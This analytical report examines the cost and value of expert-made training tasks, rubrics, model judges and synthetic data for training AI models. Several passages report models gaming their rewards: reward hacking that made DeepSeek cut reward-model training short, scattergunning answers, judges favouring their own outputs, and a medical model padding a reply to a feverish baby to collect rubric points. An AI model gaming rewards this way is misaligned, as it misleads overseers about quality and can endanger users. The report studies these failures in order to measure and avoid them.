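
which is largest when

q = c × k / (1 − k)

With $2,400 of computing per task, the best price varies widely with k:

| k | Extra value from doubling what a task costs to make | Best price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | about $270 |
| 0.3 | 23% | about $1,030 |
| 0.5 | 41% | $2,400 |

Erdil and colleagues in effect assume that k is about 0.5, since they recommend spending about as much on a task as on its computing. They give no measurement of how a task's value rises with its cost. The formula does support their prediction that spending per task will rise in proportion to computing per task, because for any given k, a fivefold increase in c makes the best price five times higher.

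### How solid are the inputs?

The $15 is a list price, not the cost of the computing. Erdil and colleagues defend using it because a chip busy with training can't serve customers, so the developer gives up that revenue. This is correct if enough customers would buy the extra output at full price, but otherwise the developer gives up less. If computing is valued at a third of the list price, the $2,400 becomes $800.

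Mechanize takes its figure of 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek's R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 answers per question. With Mechanize's other figures, 16 attempts cost $120 per run and $600 over five runs. When DeepSeek trained another version, R1-Zero, it went through the questions 1.6 times in a single run. Counting those repeats raises the cost to $192 per run and $960 over five.

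The length of an attempt matters even more. R1-Zero could write at most 65,536 tokens per answer, so even at Grok 4's price, the computing for one question in its training run cost no more than about $25. Most of its reinforcement learning used mathematics, code and logic problems, which need far fewer steps than rebuilding a company's software. Attempts at hard programming tasks can run to millions of tokens. An average of 500,000 tokens per attempt is reasonable for the most demanding tasks but much too high for a developer's whole collection of tasks.

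A higher estimate follows from a reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The reader suggested that developers might make about 10,000 attempts per task, in 100 rounds of training with 100 attempts each, which would cost $75,000 at Mechanize's $7.50 per attempt. But R1-Zero's training used each question only once or twice in 10,400 rounds, so 100 rounds on one task seems unlikely, at least for a developer with a large collection of tasks.

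Changing both the price and the number of attempts has a large effect. If a model makes 16 attempts in each of five runs, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at a third of the list price, the computing for a task costs $200. Even with k at 0.5, the developer should pay only about $200 for the task. The argument is sound for long, difficult tasks that a model attempts many times, but it doesn't show that most tasks are too cheap.

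Mechanize also has a direct interest in the conclusion, because it builds environments and sells them to the leading developers. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This is a reason to check the assumptions that raise the recommended price, including the list price and the 64 attempts, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The forecast and the prices

The latest task prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews, around January 2026, about five months after the forecast. The usual range was still $200 to $2,000, so the prediction that a few thousand dollars would be normal had not yet come true. However, the forecast ran until August 2026 and covered only flagship models, for which developers may pay more than usual.

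Mechanize's own costs per task are higher than that range. It advertises salaries of $300,000 to $400,000 for its software engineers, or about $5,800 to $7,700 a week. It says one engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish, and a typical task takes about a week. A single sale at $2,000 would fall far short of the engineer's salary for that week. If five developers bought the same task, each would have to pay only about $1,200 to $1,500 to cover the salary, well within the usual range. Task prices under $2,000 can therefore be consistent with the expensive, carefully made tasks that Erdil and colleagues recommend.

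Other researchers also favor quality over quantity. In July 2026, Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* described environments for models that operate computers, built on the principle of "fidelity over sheer count". The environments target abilities that the models lack and change as the models improve. This is consistent with the forecast's direction, though not necessarily with its price.

The future price of a task also depends on how much of the work engineers can hand over to AI. Engineers at Mechanize write little code themselves and spend most of their time directing coding agents, so computing already replaces some of the labor that goes into a task. Most of the remaining effort goes into checking and repeatedly correcting the grader, and the company has begun to automate parts of that too. It still expects tasks to become complex enough to need teams of engineers. If automation keeps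 up with this complexity, prices could stay under $2,000 even as tasks get much harder.

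## How much does expert data improve a model, and does the gain carry to other fields?

In 2026 several companies measured how much expert-made tasks improve a model. They trained open models, whose weights anyone can download, on one or two thousand of these tasks and tested them before and after. Most of these companies sell such tasks. Earlier experiments by researchers with nothing to sell had found that a very small set of examples can change a model a great deal.

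### A thousand examples, or one

For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote the other 250 themselves. Human raters judged the model's answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that demonstrations mainly teach it what style to answer in.

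Two papers from early 2025 used small, well-chosen datasets to train models in mathematical reasoning. *LIMO* used 817 worked solutions and *s1* used 1,000, and each produced a 32-billion-parameter model that scored about 57% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Google's Gemini model wrote the solutions for *s1*, so that result is evidence that such a dataset can work even if experts don't write it.

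Wang and colleagues went further the same year and used reinforcement learning on a single, repeated mathematics problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when they trained it on 1,200 problems. Most of the rise came from learning to present answers in the expected format, and the other 8.6 points came from better mathematics.

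Since one problem can't teach a model mathematics, the model most likely already had the ability from pre-training, and training made it use that ability more often. OpenAI interpreted its InstructGPT results the same way. If this holds generally, developers need experts mainly to show models what good work looks like, and a few thousand hours per field may be enough. But chat and competition mathematics are common online. Skills that rarely appear there may need far more examples, because the model would have learned less about them in pre-training.

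### Training on professional work

Mercor tests models on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. According to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*, the tasks take place in 33 of Mercor's simulated worlds, which average more than 160 files each. Each task has a rubric of about four pass-or-fail criteria. The main figures below are first-attempt success rates, where a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion.

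*Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports the effect of training GLM 4.6, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 874 more tasks of this kind. None of the tasks or projects appeared in the benchmark. The company Applied Compute trained the model on each task once, with reinforcement learning. Before training, GLM 4.6 solved 3.8% of the benchmark's 480 tasks on the first attempt. Training nearly doubled that share overall and tripled it in corporate law. The absolute gain was small, since 3.8% is about 18 tasks and the trained model solved at most about 18 more. At $1,000 a task, the training set would have cost $874,000.

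One test task asked whether a company's payments to its shareholders complied with US tax law. The original model assumed that the payments matched the ownership stakes and wrote a professional-looking memo approving them. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the sums with short programs, and found that the company had overpaid one shareholder in two years. Training evidently taught the model to look things up and check them. It may not have taught the model any tax law, since the tax code was already among the task's files.

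Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 1,928 tasks and a stronger model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. The model's success rate rose from 16.1% to 27.3%, or about 54 more tasks completed. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model gained a similar amount. Mercor published the training program and the trained weights, so outsiders can check the result, but it still sells the training tasks.

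In the same experiment, the score also depended on the software that connected the smaller model to its files and tools. The engineers repaired this software before training the model. The slideshow tool, for example, had returned no output even when it succeeded. The repairs raised the model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training. Mercor estimates that, without the repairs, one pass of training on the expert tasks would have raised the score by about as much.

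Mercor's figures from February need more caution. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Applied Compute built by training GLM 4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. It solved 26.6% of the corporate law tasks, the highest score at the time. But the original and trained models ran in different software, and the trained one used about four times as many tokens per attempt and gave final answers three times as long. The length matters because Mercor (2026) later changed the benchmark's grader to stop rewarding "scattergunning", in which a model offers many answers in the hope that one is right. Foody and colleagues doubted that scattergunning explained the gain, partly because the original GLM 4.7 often replied only that it couldn't find the files, which made its average answer short.

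Surge AI has published similar results. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional computer parts retailer. The model's success rate on 150 other tasks from the same retailer rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. With so few test tasks, chance could account for several points of the difference.

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 expert-written requests, such as requests for schedules and business documents with many requirements. Each request had a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria. The share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost the same as for a model about 60 times larger that did not have this training. The researchers ran the training only once and warn that the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

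| Experiment | Seller | Expert tasks | Before | After | Points gained per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.6, professional services | Mercor | 874 | 3.8% | about 7% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5, professional services | Mercor | 1,928 | 16.1% | 27.3% | 0.6 |
| GLM 4.6, customer support | Surge | 1,000 | 25.4% | 36.8% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, complex requests | Surge | about 900 | 57.9% | 73.4% | 1.7 |

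The tests differ in difficulty, and the last row counts criteria instead of whole tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank the vendors. If each task cost $1,000, each percentage point gained would have cost roughly $60,000 to $250,000, which is very little for a developer with billions to spend.

All four results come from companies that profit when developers believe the results, and a vendor is unlikely to publish an experiment that failed. None of the experiments included training the same model on an equal number of tasks made by non-experts or by software. The gains are therefore evidence for training on relevant tasks in general, and how much the experts contributed is unknown. Mehta and colleagues list such a comparison as future work for the customer-support tasks.

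The trained models are still far behind the leading models. Mercor's leaderboard now lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with a success rate of 82.4% on APEX-Agents. Google may well have trained on similar tasks, but it also has much more computing power, and we can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

### Does it matter who writes the rubric?

Gunjal and colleagues compared expert and non-expert rubrics. In their HealthBench experiment, they also tried other sources of reward for the same medical conversations.

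| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| A grader with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model that could see a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using any rubric raised scores by at least 8 points, and having a physician write it added less than 3. A model given a good reference answer wrote rubrics that worked as well as the physicians' did. Gunjal and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells expert data, so they had no commercial reason to favor this result. This method still takes expert time, because someone has to supply or approve the reference answers, but writing one answer is much less work than refining a rubric.

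*RubricBench* (2026) reports a much larger gap. People using rubrics to pick the better of two answers chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini-written ones. When Gemini chose, it scored 83% and 54%. Guessing would have scored 50%.

The two results may be compatible. RubricBench measures individual verdicts, while a training run averages over thousands of them, so flawed rubrics can do limited harm if their flaws differ from task to task. Recurring flaws are more dangerous because the model will learn to exploit them, but a human author can look for them. At Surge, once the author and the grader agree about an answer, the author edits it so that the correct verdict is reversed, then checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem without alliteration, and the grader counted the words "his heart" as alliteration, so the author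 had to define the term more carefully.

### Where the gains flatten

Foody and colleagues observed that GLM 4.6 improved in almost a straight line during the January training, and inferred that more tasks would keep producing gains. This is weak evidence about what larger purchases would do, because the line covers only 874 tasks and a rise from about 4% to 7%, and nearly any curve looks straight over such a short stretch. The February experiment used twice as many tasks but a different model, so comparing the two results doesn't show how gains change as tasks are added.

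*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates three ways to enlarge a training set. A developer can add distinct tasks, add environments, or make more attempts at the tasks it already has. For distinct tasks, the paper finds a power law with an exponent of about 0.25. In laws of this kind, the exponent usually describes how quickly error shrinks:

removable error = constant × (number of tasks)^(−0.25)

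Removable error is the part of a model's error that more tasks of the same kind could eliminate. Under this law, doubling the number of tasks cuts the removable error by 16%, and halving it takes 16 times as many tasks. The table's starting value, a removable error of 50 points at 1,000 tasks, is invented.

| Distinct tasks | Removable error | Gain from the last doubling | Cost per point gained, at $1,000 a task |
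|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.0 | | |
| 2,000 | 42.0 | 8.0 | $126,000 |
| 4,000 | 35.4 | 6.7 | $299,000 |
| 8,000 | 29.7 | 5.6 | $711,000 |
| 16,000 | 25.0 | 4.7 | $1,690,000 |

The model keeps improving with each doubling of the data, but each point of improvement costs about 2.4 times as much as in the previous doubling. A developer would probably move to another field long before buying 16,000 tasks in one, because the first thousand tasks in a new field still bring large gains.

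Adding training environments also helps, but the evidence that each new one helps less is weak. In *EnvFactory* (2026), small models got better at using software tools as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The paper interprets the smaller second gain as diminishing returns, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first, so its gain would have been smaller even if every environment had been equally useful.

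Repeating tasks is another way to get more from them. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that when mathematics data is scarce, the total number of examples a model trains on, including repeats, matters more than the number of distinct examples. Models kept improving when they trained on the same problems a moderate number of times.

The variety of training data may matter more than its volume. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two training sets for an 8-billion-parameter model. One had 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and the other had 20,000 software-generated problems of four kinds. The smaller, more varied set led to better scores on tests of mathematics, which neither set covered, and on programming tests when the model had ten tries at each problem. Because the varied problems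 came from software, the result may not hold for the varied expert data that vendors sell.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that more varied and higher-quality tasks can increase the gains from additional computing as well. When OpenAI trained o1, using about 100 times as much computing for reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from roughly 33% to 66%, or about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. These figures are readings from a chart whose axis had no numbers. Epoch AI thinks the returns have probably improved since then, in large part because developers have better and more diverse tasks.

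Once a model always passes the easier tasks, harder ones must restore some of the gain from training, but it is less clear how much. The vendors deliberately made their tasks hard but did not train the same model on an equal number of easier tasks for comparison.

### Does training in one field help in another?

If training on legal work also makes a model a better accountant, developers need far fewer experts. Mercor's Foody told The Verge that "reinforcement learning has a limited generalization radius", so developers have to build material for everything they want to improve. The usual idea of artificial general intelligence includes the opposite expectation. *Feeding the machine* gives the example of a system that has learned mathematics and accounting and can then do a person's taxes without further training on tax law, each state's rules or the latest version of TurboTax.

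Foody obviously stands to benefit if gains carry only to closely related fields, but academic work partly supports his view. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. The team includes Zhu and Kang, who estimated the cost of labeling.

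Results varied widely among the 18 models. Only 10 improved in their own fields, and 6 improved elsewhere. Three models lost more than 20 points outside their fields, while the others gained an average of 1.3 points there. Some of the losses may reflect poorly formatted answers. One model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers to each question. Guessing would score about 33%, so the model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form even before the training.

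Hu and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment. They made three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Mathematics training also improved programming, but it lowered scores on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics and worse at its own subjects. This odd result makes the experiment a poor test of whether legal training helps in medicine, because there was no gain in the trained subjects that could carry over to others.

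Other studies find that training carries over to some fields more than others. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic but mostly leveled off near 30% after training on anything else.

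Both papers suggest that transfer depends on how well pre-training covered the field. Mathematics and code are common on the web, so training in other fields can draw out ability the model already has. This fits the experiments that used a thousand examples or one. Even in mathematics and code, transfer was weaker on harder tests, and it helped much more with basic programming exercises than with recent contest problems.

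Training in one field can also help another in some experiments and hurt it in others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that mathematics training often made models worse at programming, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found. In *ROSS* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model trained only on mathematics, partly by relearning from its own earlier attempts, improved on every programming and instruction-following test in the comparison. Transfer evidently depends on the model and training method as well as the two fields.

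The vendors mostly used much larger models in their experiments, and they report more transfer. After the customer-support training, GLM 4.6 rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on a separate test of retail support, a closely related field. It also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks include managing servers and grading students' coursework. Surge's 4-billion-parameter model, trained only on single requests, improved from 41.1% to 51.2% on a test of long conversations. Mercor's two Qwen models also improved on a benchmark of command-line work, though their training tasks came from law, banking and consulting.

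The part of the training that carried over seems to be a way of working. After training, GLM 4.7 ran code in 98% of its attempts, up from 19%. In Surge's experiment, GLM 4.6 took more steps on Toolathlon after training, apparently to check its work. But Mercor's training made no measurable difference on two tests of difficult academic knowledge. Habits such as reading the files and checking the sums are useful in almost any office job, unlike knowledge of what a bankruptcy court expects.

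If that is right, transfer should be largest for the first few professions a developer trains on. Data from later professions would add fewer general habits, so it would be worth its cost only if it taught enough knowledge specific to the field. Foody's radius would therefore be short for the models that developers care about most, which have presumably learned the habits already, and longer for the open models in his company's experiments.

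Transfer also depends on the training method and the choice of tasks. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 tool-use examples raised average scores with unfamiliar tools by only about one point. A method that adapted the environment as the model learned produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large from the same examples. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended tasks that share common skills, and another said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as others.

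### The cost of teaching every occupation

Suppose that nothing transfers, and that developers have to teach every kind of work separately. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a US Department of Labor list of 923 occupations and 18,797 work tasks. Lawyers have 22 of these, including drafting wills and contracts, advising clients and supervising legal assistants. With 1,000 training tasks for each, at $1,000 apiece, the total is

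18,797 × 1,000 × $1,000 = about $18.8 billion

The 18.8 million tasks required would cost less than the $32 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on training models in 2026, and several developers could share the cost. But the order would be very large for the vendors. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, about 0.3% of the number required.

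Computing could cost more than the experts. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, training on all 18.8 million tasks would cost $45 billion, or $3.8 billion at the lower figure of $200 per task.

| Change in assumptions | Cost of expert data |
|---|---|
| None | $18.8 billion |
| A fifth of the training tasks need replacing every year | $3.8 billion a year after the first |
| Each training task costs $20,000 | $376 billion |
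| Each kind of work needs 16,000 training tasks | $301 billion |
| One set of 1,000 covers a whole occupation | $0.9 billion |
| One set of 1,000 covers a whole job family | $22 million |

The $18.8 billion is an upper bound only in that it allows for no transfer. Repeat purchases and longer tasks could push the cost higher. New laws, software and company procedures make old tasks obsolete, and Kang expects companies to keep buying data as their workflows change. Longer tasks would raise the price because $1,000 pays for only about six hours of expert work. A consulting team's month-long project can't fit into six hours, although a developer might train on parts of it.

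Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully, is harder to price. An experienced lawyer may know that a client is about to reject an offer but be unable to write a criterion for recognizing it. Other knowledge is written down but belongs to one organization. In the revised APEX-Agents, Mercor hid some of the information a task required in emails and other files, because professionals often look through past documents to learn their employer's conventions. Training can teach a model to search for those conventions, but no general dataset contains every firm's.

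The figure of 1,000 training tasks is also a guess. The models that trained on roughly that many professional tasks still failed more than 60% of their tests. If the power law above applied to every kind of work, halving the removable error would take 16 times as many tasks and cost about $300 billion.

Nobody has assumed that each of a lawyer's 22 kinds of work needs its own 1,000 tasks. Mercor's 1,928 tasks covered three professions, or about 640 each. Covering the whole economy at 1,000 tasks per occupation would cost $0.9 billion, and 16 times as many tasks would cost about $15 billion. Many occupations also share work such as scheduling and writing reports, and much of the listed work is physical, which a language model can't do from a computer.

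Models could generate more training tasks from the ones experts write. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes expanding a few dozen handmade professional tasks into a larger training set, and *WorkFactory* (2026) describes more than 110,000 synthesized tasks that improved three models on four tests of professional work. If 36 handmade tasks were enough to start this process for each of the 18,797 kinds of work, the handmade tasks would cost about $0.7 billion.

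For most occupations, developers can't yet tell how much a model has gained from training in other fields. Only 924 of 18,797 kinds of work have at least five test questions in the 29 benchmarks that Mercor examined, and it estimates that 90% of American working hours go to work with little or no coverage. Mercor, which sells tests, calls these figures provisional because a longer list of benchmarks would cover more. Still, to find out whether training on lawyers' work had taught a model to do a court clerk's job, a developer would first have to pay court clerks to write a test.

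## Can automatic checks and AI feedback replace experts?

Paying court clerks to write a test, or lawyers to write a thousand tasks, makes sense only if no cheaper method would be good enough. Developers have four main alternatives: they can check a model's answers with a program, have another model judge them, use a model to generate training examples, or learn from rivals' models or their own users. The better these work, the higher the elasticity of substitution between computing and expert time.

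### Answers that a program can check

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model can learn to reason without imitating any human solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using mathematics, code and logic problems. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following the required format, and nobody wrote out the reasoning or ranked the answers.

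R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model attempted each problem several times and gave its most common answer. Some accounts give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. That figure comes from DeepSeek's original report, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes, and DeepSeek later revised it. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's.

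The result depended on human work that was already freely available. DeepSeek's base model had been pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. During reinforcement learning, it began to pause, reconsider and correct itself, and DeepSeek presents this as something the model discovered through trial and error. However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model sometimes did this before any reinforcement learning. A verifier may therefore achieve less in a field where people rarely publish their reasoning.

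Somebody also had to supply the problems and the correct answers, though one answer key can score any number of attempts.

With a proof checker, developers don't even need an answer key. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so developers can use problems that nobody has solved. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and then looks for a proof. In some cases, it has produced a complete proof of an open research problem in about 24 hours without help. Mathematicians then write the explanation.

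In early August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians and computer scientists had made no progress for at least a decade. According to Willison (2026), each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's list prices, and $2,000 would pay an average Mercor expert for about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them. In October it released 722 more papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

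Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't check that this statement is the theorem in the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena post: for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. A mathematician has to compare the statement in the code with the one in the paper, which is much quicker than checking a long proof line by line.

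Experts also have to decide how to express mathematics formally. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the new systems but warn that rushing to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. So even the field with the best verifier still needs some expert work, though only a small amount for each proof.

### Where the program can't decide

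R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. It was also weak at writing. DeepSeek made R1, the model it released for general use, by adding a few thousand examples in a conversational style, then more imitation and reinforcement learning. The table compares the two models.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
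| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Quality of answers to general requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The extra training hardly changed the mathematics score but greatly improved answers to ordinary requests. Training with verifiable rewards alone had not produced most of that improvement.

DeepSeek was cautious about using a model in place of the missing verifier. It used no reward models for reasoning problems, because models in training learn to exploit them. For general requests, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with them led to reward hacking. For tasks with no reliable signal, such as writing, it paid people to annotate data.

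Many other kinds of work have a verifier that covers only part of the job or takes too long. One researcher told Barber and Denain that some programs are much better designed than others that pass the same tests. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. The outcome of a lawsuit would be an excellent check on a legal strategy, but it takes years and nobody can run the same case 64 times.

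### Models as judges

Developers have used AI feedback in place of human judgments since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. In that method, people write a short list of principles. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and later chooses which of two answers follows them better. Developers then train a reward model on those choices, as they would on a human labeler's. This general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In 2023, Google researchers found that for summaries and ordinary conversation, RLAIF worked about as well as training on the same number of human judgments.

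AI feedback soon became routine. For R1's general training, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of answers four times each, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats today's rubrics as a continuation of the same idea. A rubric adapts the general criteria in a constitution to a single request.

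Judging an answer involves deciding what a good answer needs and then checking whether this one has it. Models do the checking very cheaply. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run that used 402 requests, a fifth of them reserved for testing, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. The run had 50 steps, with 32 requests per step and eight answers per request, so the grader checked 12,800 answers against about 95,000 criteria. The grading cost roughly $12. If an expert took five minutes per answer, the same work would take more than 1,000 hours and cost about $91,000 at $85 an hour.

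The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined, so the gains had stopped before this short run ended. Even so, buying criteria rather than scores from experts saves developers a huge amount on grading, which is why they do it.

### How far do models agree with professionals?

Cheap grading is useful only if it is accurate. OpenAI tested this with GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, ideally without knowing which is which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each comparison takes more than an hour. OpenAI collected nine for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which would cost at least $168,000 at Mercor's average pay. So it also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to do the comparisons.

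Each verdict counts as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and

agreement = 1 − (difference between the two verdicts)

The grader's average agreement with the experts was 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%. The gap is more significant than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's margin above 50% was about three quarters of the experts' margin.

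If there were no ties and the experts and the grader made mistakes independently, each expert would be right in about 82% of comparisons and the grader in about 74%.

But the mistakes probably aren't independent. The grader agreed with experts less often about work from OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models tend to favor their own answers. A model in training could exploit that preference. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because the grader had no internet access or could run only one programming language. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may agree with experts more often.

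### Who decides what a good answer needs?

Models are worse at writing criteria than at applying them. *RubricBench*, which compared human-written and Gemini-written rubrics, also tested seven models as judges of paired answers. The models chose correctly 47–60% of the time with rubrics they had written themselves and 73–85% of the time with human-written ones. Every model improved by at least 22 points with the human rubrics.

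In this experiment, more computing was close to useless as a replacement for human criteria. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 of its own rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and a Gemini model's accuracy stayed at about 57%. The Gemini model's accuracy rose from 75% to 85% when it used eight human criteria instead of two.

In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3%.

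The benchmark overstates the problem for ordinary requests because its creators chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. This may be one reason Gunjal and colleagues found only a small difference between physicians' rubrics and a model's when they trained on HealthBench.

Model-written medical rubrics have the same weakness in a milder form. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models captured some of the general intent of HealthBench's rubrics but missed the detailed clinical criteria. Their rubrics were closer to the human ones when the models were given rubrics for similar questions, and closer still when they were trained on human rubrics. Existing physician-written rubrics can therefore reduce the work of writing new ones, but physicians still have to write the first ones.

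A flawed reward can do serious damage that the developer doesn't notice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical requests and earned points for each criterion it met. Its ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that weren't used in training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that request, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long answer.

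The problem came largely from adding up the points. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the correct decision about urgent care and is far easier to produce. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming one more item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then grouped the criteria, so that a group earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1, and the ordinary score rose to 35.0. The untrained model, however, got its 54.1 with cautious answers that left out most of what the ordinary criteria required. A model did all of this grading, so clinicians might judge the answers differently. But without the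 physicians' separate criteria, the developer would have seen only an improvement.

### Stretching a few expert judgments

Some methods use a small amount of expert work to guide a much larger amount of automatic grading. Bansal, Amer and colleagues from the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rephrase questions so that a search system finds the right documents (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, 2026). Experts graded about 100 rephrased questions and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, checked that a model using it ranked the questions as the experts had, then used that model to score the training attempts. The results were up to 6% better than with pass-or-fail rewards.

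At eight attempts per question, one pass through the roughly 79,000 training questions would require more than 600,000 scores, all derived from those 100 judgments. But the experiment is weak evidence about finance, because it used general-knowledge questions with known answers and based part of the reward on whether the search had found the answer. The improvement may also have come from using finer scores, regardless of who set the criteria.

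*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a method that requires no new expert work. A model writes criteria that distinguish published expert writing from a second model's attempts, the second model trains on those criteria, and the cycle repeats. The method produced large gains in academic writing, fiction and Wikipedia articles, though the learned criteria "do not yet fully capture expert quality". It also needs plenty of finished expert work, and most legal memos and patient records are confidential.

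### What the same money buys

A model can also write the training examples. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost on two tasks, giving helpful answers and summarizing posts. They estimated that a human judgment costs $1.30, based on what Anthropic had paid crowd workers for a similar dataset, and that a synthetic pair costs 1 or 2 cents.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs |
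|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

To make the synthetic pairs for helpfulness, an 8-billion-parameter model played a user with a randomly chosen personality and wrote two answers to the user's last message. A 32-billion-parameter model then voted 32 times on which answer was better. The voting cost $1,053 and the writing cost $16.

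Banerjee and colleagues trained Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Another model checked their answers to 2,048 test requests against reference answers. At every budget where the team tested both kinds of data, the synthetic data did at least as well as every human source.

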